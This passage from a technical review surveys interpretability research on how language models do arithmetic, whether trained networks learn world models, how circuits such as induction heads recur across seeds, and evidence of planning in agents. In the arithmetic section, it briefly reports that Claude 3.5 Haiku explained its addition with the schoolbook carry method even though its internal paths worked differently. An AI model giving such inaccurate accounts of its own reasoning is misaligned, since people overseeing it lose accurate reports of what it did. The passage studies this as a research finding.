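Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. The models completed problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number was a single token. To find the components that mattered, the team copied activity from one problem into another and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where hidden units in the second half of the network produce the answer. Llama3-8B kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer, when the team replaced all activity outside these components with its average. About 200 hidden units in each of 16 layers, or 1.5% of the units in those layers, were enough to perform any one operation well.

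Most of these units respond to a simple pattern. One is active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many rules each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they give it the highest score, although no single rule identifies the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. They defined the types of rule by looking at examples, and an automated procedure then matched 91% of the important units to at least one type.

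They tested the rules by disabling units. Disabling every unit of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit that type's rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. In a stricter test, they used the numbers in a problem to work out which rules should apply, then disabled only the units for those rules. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 such units per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heuristic units did much less damage.

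The rules do not seem to have replaced an earlier procedure. In Pythia-6.9B, they accumulated gradually from the earliest point in training that the team examined, when the model had just become good at arithmetic. More heuristic units applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules.

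### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the same kind of calculation very differently. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

The researchers started with how the models represent a single number a. Its representation closely fits a weighted combination of nine quantities: a itself, and

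cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. Height gives the number's size, and position around a circle of period 10 gives its last digit. To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced GPT-J's activity for that number. Inserting the real activity for the right number raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.34. Inserting only the fitted helix raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms.

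In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. Hidden units in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers read the answer from it. About 1% of the hidden units are enough to solve 80% of the problems. Replacing the inputs to these units with fitted waves in a, b and a + b gave about 75% of the accuracy achieved with the real inputs.

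Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, which they suspect uses trigonometric identities. The Pizza algorithm also starts from circles but combines them differently, so the evidence that the models represent the sum as a helix is stronger than the evidence that they compute it with the Clock algorithm.

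The periods come from the data more than from addition. The number 10 has no special role in adding whole numbers, but people write numbers in base 10, so the last digit repeats every ten numbers. Someone who considered the notation as well as the task could have predicted these periods, although Kantamneni and Tegmark say they were surprising at first.

### Rough size and last digit

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path combines "about 36" with "about 60" to estimate that the answer is near 92. Another uses a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Together, they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. The model doesn't need to carry a 1, because the estimate already includes it.

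Researchers found these paths by describing the model's activity in terms of features, which are patterns that each respond to something recognisable, and then suppressing some of them. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for rough size left the last-digit path intact. The features reproduced the model's activity with an error of about 22%, so they may have missed part of the calculation. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method, including the carry.

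The table of last digits is useful because of how hidden units work. Before applying its threshold, a unit that receives separate contributions from a and b adds them to get u(a) + v(b). For any such unit,

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)].

If the unit is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right is positive. The unit is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No unit of this kind can detect "the sum is 5" directly, so the model needs an intermediate step such as the table.

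A piecemeal rule can apply very widely. The model, for example, also uses the same table outside plain sums. In a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, the table helped it predict the year 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 changed the year to 1998.

### Whether these accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. A unit that responds to even numbers follows a wave of period 2, and a unit that responds to a range of numbers can follow part of a much longer wave. So the same unit can count as a heuristic or as part of a calculation with waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied two of the same models as Nikankin and colleagues.

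The studies disagree about how much the waves explain. Nikankin and colleagues consider periodic features only part of a more complex mechanism. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some important features respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, and these features cannot be described with just a few waves. In GPT-J, the helix did worse than a general nine-dimensional summary of the activity on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

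*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) connects the two descriptions by showing that units that look like heuristics individually carry out an orderly calculation together. The paper identifies 28 hidden units in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer, that help to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The units form separate clusters, and each cluster computes the sum for a wave of a different period.

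Task analysis failed to predict how a language model calculates with months. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The task is addition modulo 12, and the natural hypothesis was that the model would use a 12-month circle, because language models represent the months in a circle and small transformers trained on modular addition compute with circles.

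Interchange interventions supported this account. Copying activity from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying activity from questions about months into ordinary sums produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The original hypothesis was based on the month questions alone, but a language model has also learned to add ordinary numbers and can reuse that mechanism.

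### Carries and longer numbers

The schoolbook prediction does better when researchers look at individual digits. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites earlier evidence that adding columns and carrying are separate steps. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. In one test, the researchers took the units circuit's activity from 347 + 415, where the units produce a carry, and inserted it into 347 + 231, where they don't. The answer should change from 578 to 582 if the carry came with it, and to 572 if it didn't. The results suggest that the digit circuits work largely independently and that other components handle carries.

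*The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when a model adds several numbers, its internal states form groups by digit, and each group divides further by the incoming carry. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises a related explanation of mistakes in ten-digit sums, in which the carry is a noisy internal signal and the answer is off by one when noise pushes that signal across the boundary between two digits.

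These findings suggest that some models track carries, but not that they can apply the schoolbook method to numbers of any length. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-1B after further training on arithmetic. The model's accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits than those in training, even after the researchers had improved its internal representation of sums. The model may have failed to represent the longer numbers or to apply the procedure to them, and the tests do not fully separate these explanations.

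### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) similarly asked whether a network trained to predict planets' positions would also learn something like Newton's law of force. Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses was enough to predict those positions. Newton's law later explained the ellipses and also applied to many other problems.

Their method, the inductive bias probe, tests how a network generalises from a little new data, without examining its internals. The researchers first choose a possible world model, which assigns a state to every input. In the board game Othello, for example, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. They then label a few inputs at random, giving inputs with the same state the same label, fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples and see how it labels other inputs.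 After repeating this with many sets of labels, they calculate

R = probability of the same label, given the same state
D = 1 − probability of the same label, given different states.

A network that generalises by state should score high on both R and D, whereas one that gave every input the same label would have a perfect R but a D of zero.

For planets, the state consists of relative positions, relative velocities and masses. These vary continuously, so the researchers instead measured how similar the network's outputs were for pairs of inputs, and compared this with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

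### A network that predicts orbits

The training data were ten million simulated solar systems, totalling 20 billion tokens. Each system had one to ten planets, with positions recorded every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token.

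The predictions were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. Their squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position. But repeating the last position already removed 99.8% of the error from guessing the average position in each orbit, so a high score on the next step is not by itself strong evidence of physical understanding.

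Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the Newtonian state. The network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar states. They also fine-tuned it to predict the forces in our solar system, using 1% of the true values, and it predicted the rest poorly.

Finally, they fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in thousands of solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different laws. Two of them appear below the true law:

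true law: F ∝ m₁m₂/r²
one sample: F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))
another sample: F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The first fitted law does not contain the distance r. The search could use only a few operations, including sine and cosine, so the odd formulas probably mean that no simple formula fitted well, not that the network computes those cosines. When run on the oracle's predictions, the same search found the true law all five times.

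The masses may explain part of the failure. In these simulations, a planet's mass affects the force on it but has practically no effect on its path, so a network can predict positions without representing that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by revealing the force at two points in each test orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the fitted law was still wrong.

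### Replies to the orbit experiment

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. When they repeated the experiment, fine-tuning greatly changed the deeper layers. The network stopped relying on quantities that vary along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied instead on constants such as mass. They therefore froze the original network and fitted linear probes to its activity. The probes recovered the inverse-square relation between force and distance, with correlations above 0.90 on unfamiliar systems, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning.

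This weakens the conclusion that the network contained no information about forces. But a probe can recover information that a network does not use, as happened with belief states, and force is closely tied to the positions that the network receives as input. Even if the original network represents the inverse-square relation, it did not use it when Vafa and colleagues gave it a new task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the training instead. They first blamed the number encoding. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random embedding, so the network initially has no information about which bins are neighbours. In Vafa's trained network, the best linear probe recovered the coordinates from the embeddings with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clusters. In simpler experiments with sine waves, the quality of this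 map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33),

where D is the amount of training data and V is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data for a map of the same quality.

Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up over successive predictions, and the planet's predicted path sometimes ended in the sun. Adding noise to the positions during training made the network more robust, and with a suitable amount of noise it predicted better than networks that used bins. But Newtonian forces clearly emerged only after the team also limited how many past positions the network could use.

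They chose a limit of two positions because of the form of Newton's equation. For a short time step Δt, if r is the distance from the sun, G is the gravitational constant and M is the sun's mass,

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous − (GM × current / r³) × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. Linear probes gave these results:

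| Positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

The network represented forces, as in Newton's account, when its context was short, and ellipses, as in Kepler's, when its context was long. Liu and colleagues had a reason to expect the first result before the experiment, but that reason depended on a restriction that the task does not impose. Their simulations also used the same GM, which sets the strength of the star's gravity, for every orbit, so two positions were enough to work out the next one. In Vafa's data, the stars' masses varied from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's, so a network would need more positions to infer the strength of gravity.

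Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. Training larger models on more data may not be enough to make them generalise in this way. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compares five architectures on eight kinds of physical system and finds that scale, prior training and more complex data help in some conditions but not reliably.

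### Why the compact law may not be the cheapest

A law is compact for people if they can write it in a few symbols and use it for many problems. Training rewards a network for answering the training questions accurately, using operations that its architecture can perform easily, and does not directly reward short or widely applicable rules. For short sums, an estimate of the answer's size and its last digit are enough, and a transformer can compute both in parallel. Carrying from column to column takes a sequence of steps and helps mainly with longer numbers.

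The orbit data also make Newton's law difficult to use. Take a planet orbiting a sun-like star at 20 astronomical units (20 times the Earth's distance from the sun), near the middle of the range in Vafa's simulations. In one week, gravity pulls it only about 0.00004 units off a straight path. Each bin is about 0.014 units wide, roughly 400 times as much, so rounding hides the effect of gravity on a single step.

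Six-month steps cause the opposite problem for planets near the star. A planet at the Earth's distance travels half its orbit between observations, so applying the force law once would give a very poor prediction. The network would have to simulate many smaller steps inside its few layers. Fitting an ellipse to many past positions averages out the rounding errors, and Kepler's rule for the planet's speed then gives its position after any interval. Someone who considered the data and the scoring as well as the laws of physics might well have predicted a solution closer to Kepler's than to Newton's.

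Training a network only on next-step predictions can also make some differences between states unimportant. For example, two different Othello boards can allow the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the right set of legal moves. In the inductive bias probe, the transformer's D score was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves, so it distinguished boards less well when they allowed the same moves. This is only a tendency, since the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on hidden Markov processes did represent differences that mattered only for later tokens.

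## Language models retrained from different seeds

Small networks trained on permutations learned different irreducible representations when retrained from new seeds, so the task did not fully determine what they learned. Language models are harder to judge because predicting text involves many smaller tasks, and a model might solve some of them the same way in every run and others differently.

Researchers first asked this question about image networks. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers from different random starting weights, and all four reached about 59% accuracy. For each unit in one network, the team found the unit in another whose activity on the same images correlated with it most strongly. Many units in the first layer had nearly perfect counterparts, but 17% had none with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37% in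 the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

A unit without a counterpart may still carry information that the other network has. One network might use six units to represent faces where another uses five, which leaves one unit unmatched. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network. In the early layers, a few units were enough, on average 4.7 in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. The team concluded that the networks learn many of the same groups of dimensions but divide them among units differently. In the deeper layers, the predictions were poor even when every unit was available, so it is unclear how much those layers had in common. The team calls it convergent learning when separately trained networks arrive at similar representations.

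### Induction heads

The induction head is the best-known candidate for a universal circuit in language models, and it also formed in the transformers that Gibson and colleagues trained on Markov chains. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and "Mrs" has just appeared again, the head finds the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Dursley" more likely to be predicted next.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed in models of every size with more than one layer, usually between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same short period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this ability.

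The evidence for the largest models was only correlational, but later work tested somewhat larger models directly. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling all the induction heads reduced the accuracy of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. The accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters fell sharply but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

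Researchers discovered this circuit by examining the internals of small trained transformers. An analyst could plausibly have predicted a circuit like it, because text often repeats names and phrases.

### The same heads in different places

According to *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025), two networks can have "the same" circuit in at least five senses. The circuits may do the same job, form at the same point in training, occupy the same position, connect to other components in the same way, or correspond to the same region of the space of possible weights.

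Trott tested two of these senses, timing and position, on heads that attend to the previous token. The test used nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. At every size, the heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. Training step alone accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly each network's best head attended to the previous token. In larger models, the heads emerged slightly earlier and attended more strongly. The heads' positions varied considerably more than their timing, especially between models of different sizes.

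*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared four seeds of a much smaller model, with two layers of eight attention heads. For each head and each of many tokens in context, the team calculated a susceptibility, which measures how small changes to the head's weights affect the prediction of that token compared with text in general. A negative value suggests the head helps predict the token, and a positive value suggests it hinders the prediction. This gave each token 16 numbers, one per head, and the team plotted tokens with similar numbers close together.

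All four networks produced a long, thin shape with the same kinds of token in the same regions. Word endings lay along one side and repeated sequences along the other. Each shape also had a "fin" of spaces that followed other spaces, which suggests that the networks count consecutive spaces. But two networks had two induction heads each while the other two had one, and the heads were mostly in different positions. The fin broke away from the main shape during training in only two of the networks.

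Some of this resemblance is less impressive than it looks. In the seed that Wang and colleagues studied most closely, 95% of the variation in susceptibilities lay along one direction, which separates tokens that the heads generally help to predict from those they generally oppose. Any network with so much of its variation along one direction would give a long, thin plot. They also note that the fin probably depends on how their tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) handles spaces.

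### Attention-head stability

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, ran a much larger test. They trained 26 versions of a GPT-style transformer with 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers, using 50 seeds for each version except the two with 12 layers, which had five each. They then gave every network the same 100 prompts and recorded each head's attention pattern, a table of how much each token attends to itself and to each earlier token. The stability of a head h is

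stability(h) = average over other networks of [max over heads j in the same layer of cos(pattern of h, pattern of j)].

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with no overlap. In an eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The least stable layer was near the middle in most of the 8- and 12-layer models, and the gap between the most and least stable layers widened with depth. Allowing a head to match heads in other layers raised the scores only slightly.

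The effect of size is harder to separate from that of depth, because the largest models had more layers and were also trained on a different, larger set of text. In later layers, removing a less stable head tended to harm the model's predictions more than removing a more stable one, though the correlations were small and noisy.

Half of the versions used Adam, a standard optimiser, and the other half used AdamW, which adds weight decay. AdamW made heads much more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only models, but barely changed how well the models predicted text. So the optimiser can affect how reproducible a mechanism is even when the task, the data and the final performance stay nearly the same.

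A head's stability score can depend on how similar the other heads in its layer are, because a head in a layer of near-duplicates is easy to match in another network. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers were the least like their neighbours, which could explain part of the dip in stability there. Stability also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, but some of that fall comes from how the score is calculated. The first token can attend only to itself, so all patterns agree there. A head that always attends to the current token and one that always attends to the previous token agree only on that first token, so their similarity is 1/n for a prompt of n tokens, which is 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for fifty. The score also doesn't measure what heads do with the information they attend to.

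The team reports that the residual stream, to which all the heads add their results, was more stable than the heads. However, they measured the stream with a different score, centred kernel alignment, which compares how each network groups the prompts by similarity. Since the two scores have different scales, the apparent difference in stability may be due as much to the scores as to the networks.

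### Matching features after a rotation

Suppose one network has 100 units carrying independent signals of equal strength. A second network carries the same signals, but each of its units mixes all 100 in equal proportions. The correlation between any unit in one network and any unit in the other is then only 0.1 or −0.1, so the method from 2015 would find no counterparts. But rotating the second network's activity would line the two up perfectly. In a transformer's residual stream, such a rotation need not change the output, provided the weights that read from the stream and write to it change to match.

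McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, claims that separately trained transformers differ in essentially this way. The main evidence comes from nine seeds of Pythia-70m and uses sparse autoencoders. These learn a dictionary of features from a network's activity, detect how strongly each feature is present, and rebuild the activity from the features. A dictionary trained on the first seed failed on the others. From the third layer onwards, its reconstructions were on average worse than simply guessing the mean activity. McCann then calculated the rotation R that minimised

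‖A₂R − A₁‖,

where A₁ and A₂ are the two networks' activity on the same text. After this rotation, the original dictionary accounted for 85–99% of the variation. The rotations were as large as random ones would be.

But good reconstruction is weak evidence that the networks share features. In a smaller model trained on sequences of brackets, the dictionaries also accounted for 94–98% of the variation in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activity. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activity that has similar overall statistics to the network's but none of its features.

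A better test is whether a feature responds to the same tokens in both networks. In Pythia, the average correlation between these responses was below 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The rotation helps, but the correlations are still too low to show that the features are the same.

McCann also trained a separate dictionary on each seed, and the features' directions matched closely without any rotation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91–0.93 in the middle layers. This is hard to reconcile with the claim, because matching features should point in nearly unrelated directions if the networks differed by a random rotation in 512 dimensions. The directions may have matched because the dictionaries started from the same random weights and stayed close to them, in which case the match would be weak evidence about the networks.

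To compare the bracket models' mechanisms, McCann aligned four of the models with a fifth, allowing for rotations and reordered components. McCann then used the effect of removing each component from the fifth model to predict the effect of removing the matching component from the others. The models gave almost identical answers, but the correlations between predicted and actual effects were only 0.52 to 0.69.

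A strict measure of similarity can miss a representation that two networks share, while a flexible one can give a high score for similarities that any network would show. Researchers who use a flexible measure can guard against this by also reporting its score for a control, such as random noise or a network trained on a different task.

### Separating the task from the architecture, data and optimiser

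Even if models trained from different seeds agreed perfectly, the cause could be their shared architecture, optimiser or training text rather than the task. A better experiment would vary the task, architecture and optimiser separately, with several seeds for each combination. If the task is responsible for a mechanism, the mechanism should remain when the architecture or optimiser changes, and disappear when it no longer helps with the task.

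Researchers have done parts of this experiment for induction heads. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. One-layer models never formed induction heads, although they trained to predict text like the others, because an ordinary induction head needs an earlier layer to mark each token with the one before it. The team then altered how attention finds tokens. It normally does this by a list of numbers called a key, and they let each key include part of the previous token's key:

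new key_j = s · key_j + (1 − s) · key_(j−1),

where training chooses s between 0 and 1. With this change, even one-layer models became much better at using earlier text, and deeper models improved sooner than before. The task made the mechanism useful, but the architecture determined whether a model could learn it.

The data also matter, as Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found when they kept the architecture fixed. They generated artificial text from the statistics of natural word pairs and varied two properties. Frequency was how often a token reappeared, and reliability was how often it was then followed by the same token as before. Across 60 models, induction heads formed when frequency was 10% and reliability was 90%, but not when the figures were reversed, although the number of repeated pairs was the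 same. The boundary was approximately

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

Repetition has to be about 37% reliable if 10% of tokens are repeats, and about 89% reliable if only 1% are. An analyst could have predicted that unreliable repetition would discourage copying, but not these thresholds.

In another experiment, the task analysis would have given the wrong answer. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the repetition they added. Even when frequency and reliability were both 90%, so that copying would have been very useful, they found no induction heads using their main measure. Using other measures, they found partial copying in some of these models.

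The timing depends on training choices too. If B is the number of sequences in each training step and C is the number of tokens in each sequence, induction heads emerge after approximately

574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62) steps.

With sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps for B = 16 and 780 for B = 512. The larger batches need fewer steps but almost nine times as much text. Predicted and observed timings correlated at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. The team fitted the constants to these runs, but the pattern held when they retrained six of the configurations with two more seeds.

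Longer sequences make induction heads emerge earlier in this formula, but can delay them on other tasks. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that, on a minimal task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the sequence length. Aoyama and colleagues explain a similar conflict between their results and another study's by noting that longer stretches of natural text contain more repeated pairs, which encourage copying, but also more irrelevant tokens, which make the right one harder to find.

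None of these studies varied the data, architecture and optimiser together. Bali and colleagues compared seeds within each optimiser, so they did not test whether a model trained with Adam learns the same heads as one trained with AdamW. The experiments that changed the architecture or the data focused on induction heads, whose function follows from next-token prediction more directly than that of most heads. They did not test what determines the middle-layer heads that vary most between seeds.

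## Agents that reach goals: world models and planning

Induction heads make text prediction easier, but a one-layer model without them can still predict text. Other tasks might allow fewer solutions. An agent is a system that chooses actions to reach goals. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a flexible agent needs a world model, meaning internal information that can be used to predict the consequences of its actions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent doesn't need one, because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions it does.

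### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability P_ss′(a), shortened here to P. The theorem assumes that these probabilities never change, that the agent sees the current state and has at least two actions, and that it can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. Here, a world model is an estimate of every P with a known limit on its error.

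The simplest goal is to reach a particular state, or to take a particular action there. Goals can also form a sequence, and the depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. A goal may offer alternatives as well, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent's policy is the rule that turns a goal and the history so far into one definite action. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy a regret bound:

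P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training. It states that anyone who can query such a policy can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

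When P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 for goals of depth 101 and at most 0.0068 for depth 10,001. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. When P is 0.001, the error bound at depth 101 is almost five times P.

### Reading probabilities from choices

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose action a in state s leads to s′ with an unknown probability P. The agent has to take action a ten times, returning to s after each try. Its first action commits it to reaching s′ either at most r times or more than r times. It cannot influence how each try turns out, so the better bet is the more probable one.

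If P is 0.3 and there are ten tries, the chance of at most two successes is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65. The best possible agent therefore bets on "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2, and switches to "at most r" when r reaches 3, the median number of successes. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from the value of r at the switch and divide by the number of tries, which gives an estimate of 0.25. With 100 tries, the switch comes at 30 and the estimate is 0.295. More tries require deeper goals, and the depth is 21 for ten tries.

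An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but the regret bound limits the error. If δ is 0.5, the agent may choose the worse bet only when that bet is at least half as likely to win as the better one. In the example with ten tries, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4. The experimenter needs only the agent's first action for each value of r, and never has to run the agent in the environment.

The argument depends on goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that it may be impossible to learn anything about the probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for the next state. For example, if every action had the same effects, every choice would be optimal whatever those effects were.

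The result is more informative than the "good regulator theorem" of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often cite for the claim that any good controller contains a model. According to Richens and colleagues, that theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's policy is deterministic, and even a policy that takes the same action in every state is deterministic.

### The experiments and a narrower guarantee

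Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for agents with the least experience and goals of depth 10. It fell to 0.031 for agents with the most experience and goals of depth 200 or more. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, yet the estimates were fairly accurate on average.

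However, these agents had explicit world models. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with those estimates. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, but it does not test whether an agent trained without a model learns one.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is competent at everything. They prove that a non-optimal agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state cannot satisfy the regret bound at every depth for any fixed δ below 1. Small shortfalls can compound, so an agent that is 99% as reliable as the best one at a single step would be only 37% as reliable over 100 independent repetitions. Increasing n in Richens's formula while holding δ fixed is therefore not a realistic way to get an almost perfect model.

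Their alternative is to certify one transition at a time. The agent chooses between getting exactly r successes in n tries and getting exactly r + 1. The best possible agent prefers r + 1 whenever

P > (r + 1)/(n + 1),

so the point at which it switches places P in an interval of width 1/(n + 1). If an agent passes the test with a δ below 0.5, the error in the estimate is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

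In a grid world with 20 states, the newer bound guaranteed an error of at most 0.67% when n was 100, compared with 5.31% from Richens's formula. But the second term of the newer bound does not shrink as n grows, so for a fixed δ above zero, Richens's bound eventually becomes tighter.

Certification also requires checking the agent's choices against the true probability, or a reliable estimate of it, so we can use it to audit an agent in a known environment but not to learn about an unknown one. Lu and colleagues prove that, for goals on which an agent performs badly, one can construct a false environment in which the same behaviour would look competent, so behaviour alone cannot show whether the agent has a wrong model or plans badly.

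An experiment in a maze with 625 states illustrated the difference. When a key and a door were at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When it had to find a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, it often got stuck in loops. These agents, too, planned with an explicit model learned from experience.

### Information without planning

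The theorem concerns what an outsider could calculate from a policy. A table listing the right action for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions, and an outsider could recover the probabilities from it. But looking up an entry involves no prediction or search. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not establish a specific use for the model, such as planning.

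They do argue that a capable agent's internal activity must encode the model, because that activity determines the policy. But this holds only for the activity across many different goals. The model is estimated by combining many choices between two bets, each of which reveals very little, so the activity behind any one decision need not contain the model. A network may also fail to use information that it encodes. For example, probes recovered forces from the orbit network, but the network did not apply them to a new task.

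Given a network's input-output function, we can use the theorem to infer information that its weights must carry, but not which algorithm it uses. The theorem also does not apply directly to Sokoban and chess, the two games in which researchers have found the best evidence of learned planning. Both games have irreversible moves, so some states cannot be reached from others, and the networks trained to play them pursue one kind of goal rather than a wide range.

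### Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network called DRC to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes but gives the network no explicit model for predicting the next state. The best version has three layers and runs them three times before each move. It solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, and Guez and colleagues took this as a sign of planning.

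In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside the network. Before fitting any probes, they predicted that the network would represent, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They based this prediction partly on the task, because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends on its neighbours, and partly on the architecture, because DRC's hidden state has the same grid layout as the board.

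The prediction was correct. Linear probes that read the activity at a single square recovered both directions much better than probes that received the board instead. The decoded directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network built several routes at a time, extending them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and replaced those that turned out to be blocked. Changing the representations steered the agent. During training, the plans emerged together with the agent's ability to benefit from extra time.

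Bush and colleagues describe the algorithm as similar to a parallel bidirectional search. They worked this out by watching the plans form, so their advance prediction was about the representation, not the algorithm. The algorithm differs from the planning algorithms that reinforcement-learning researchers commonly use, so someone who had expected one of those would have been wrong.

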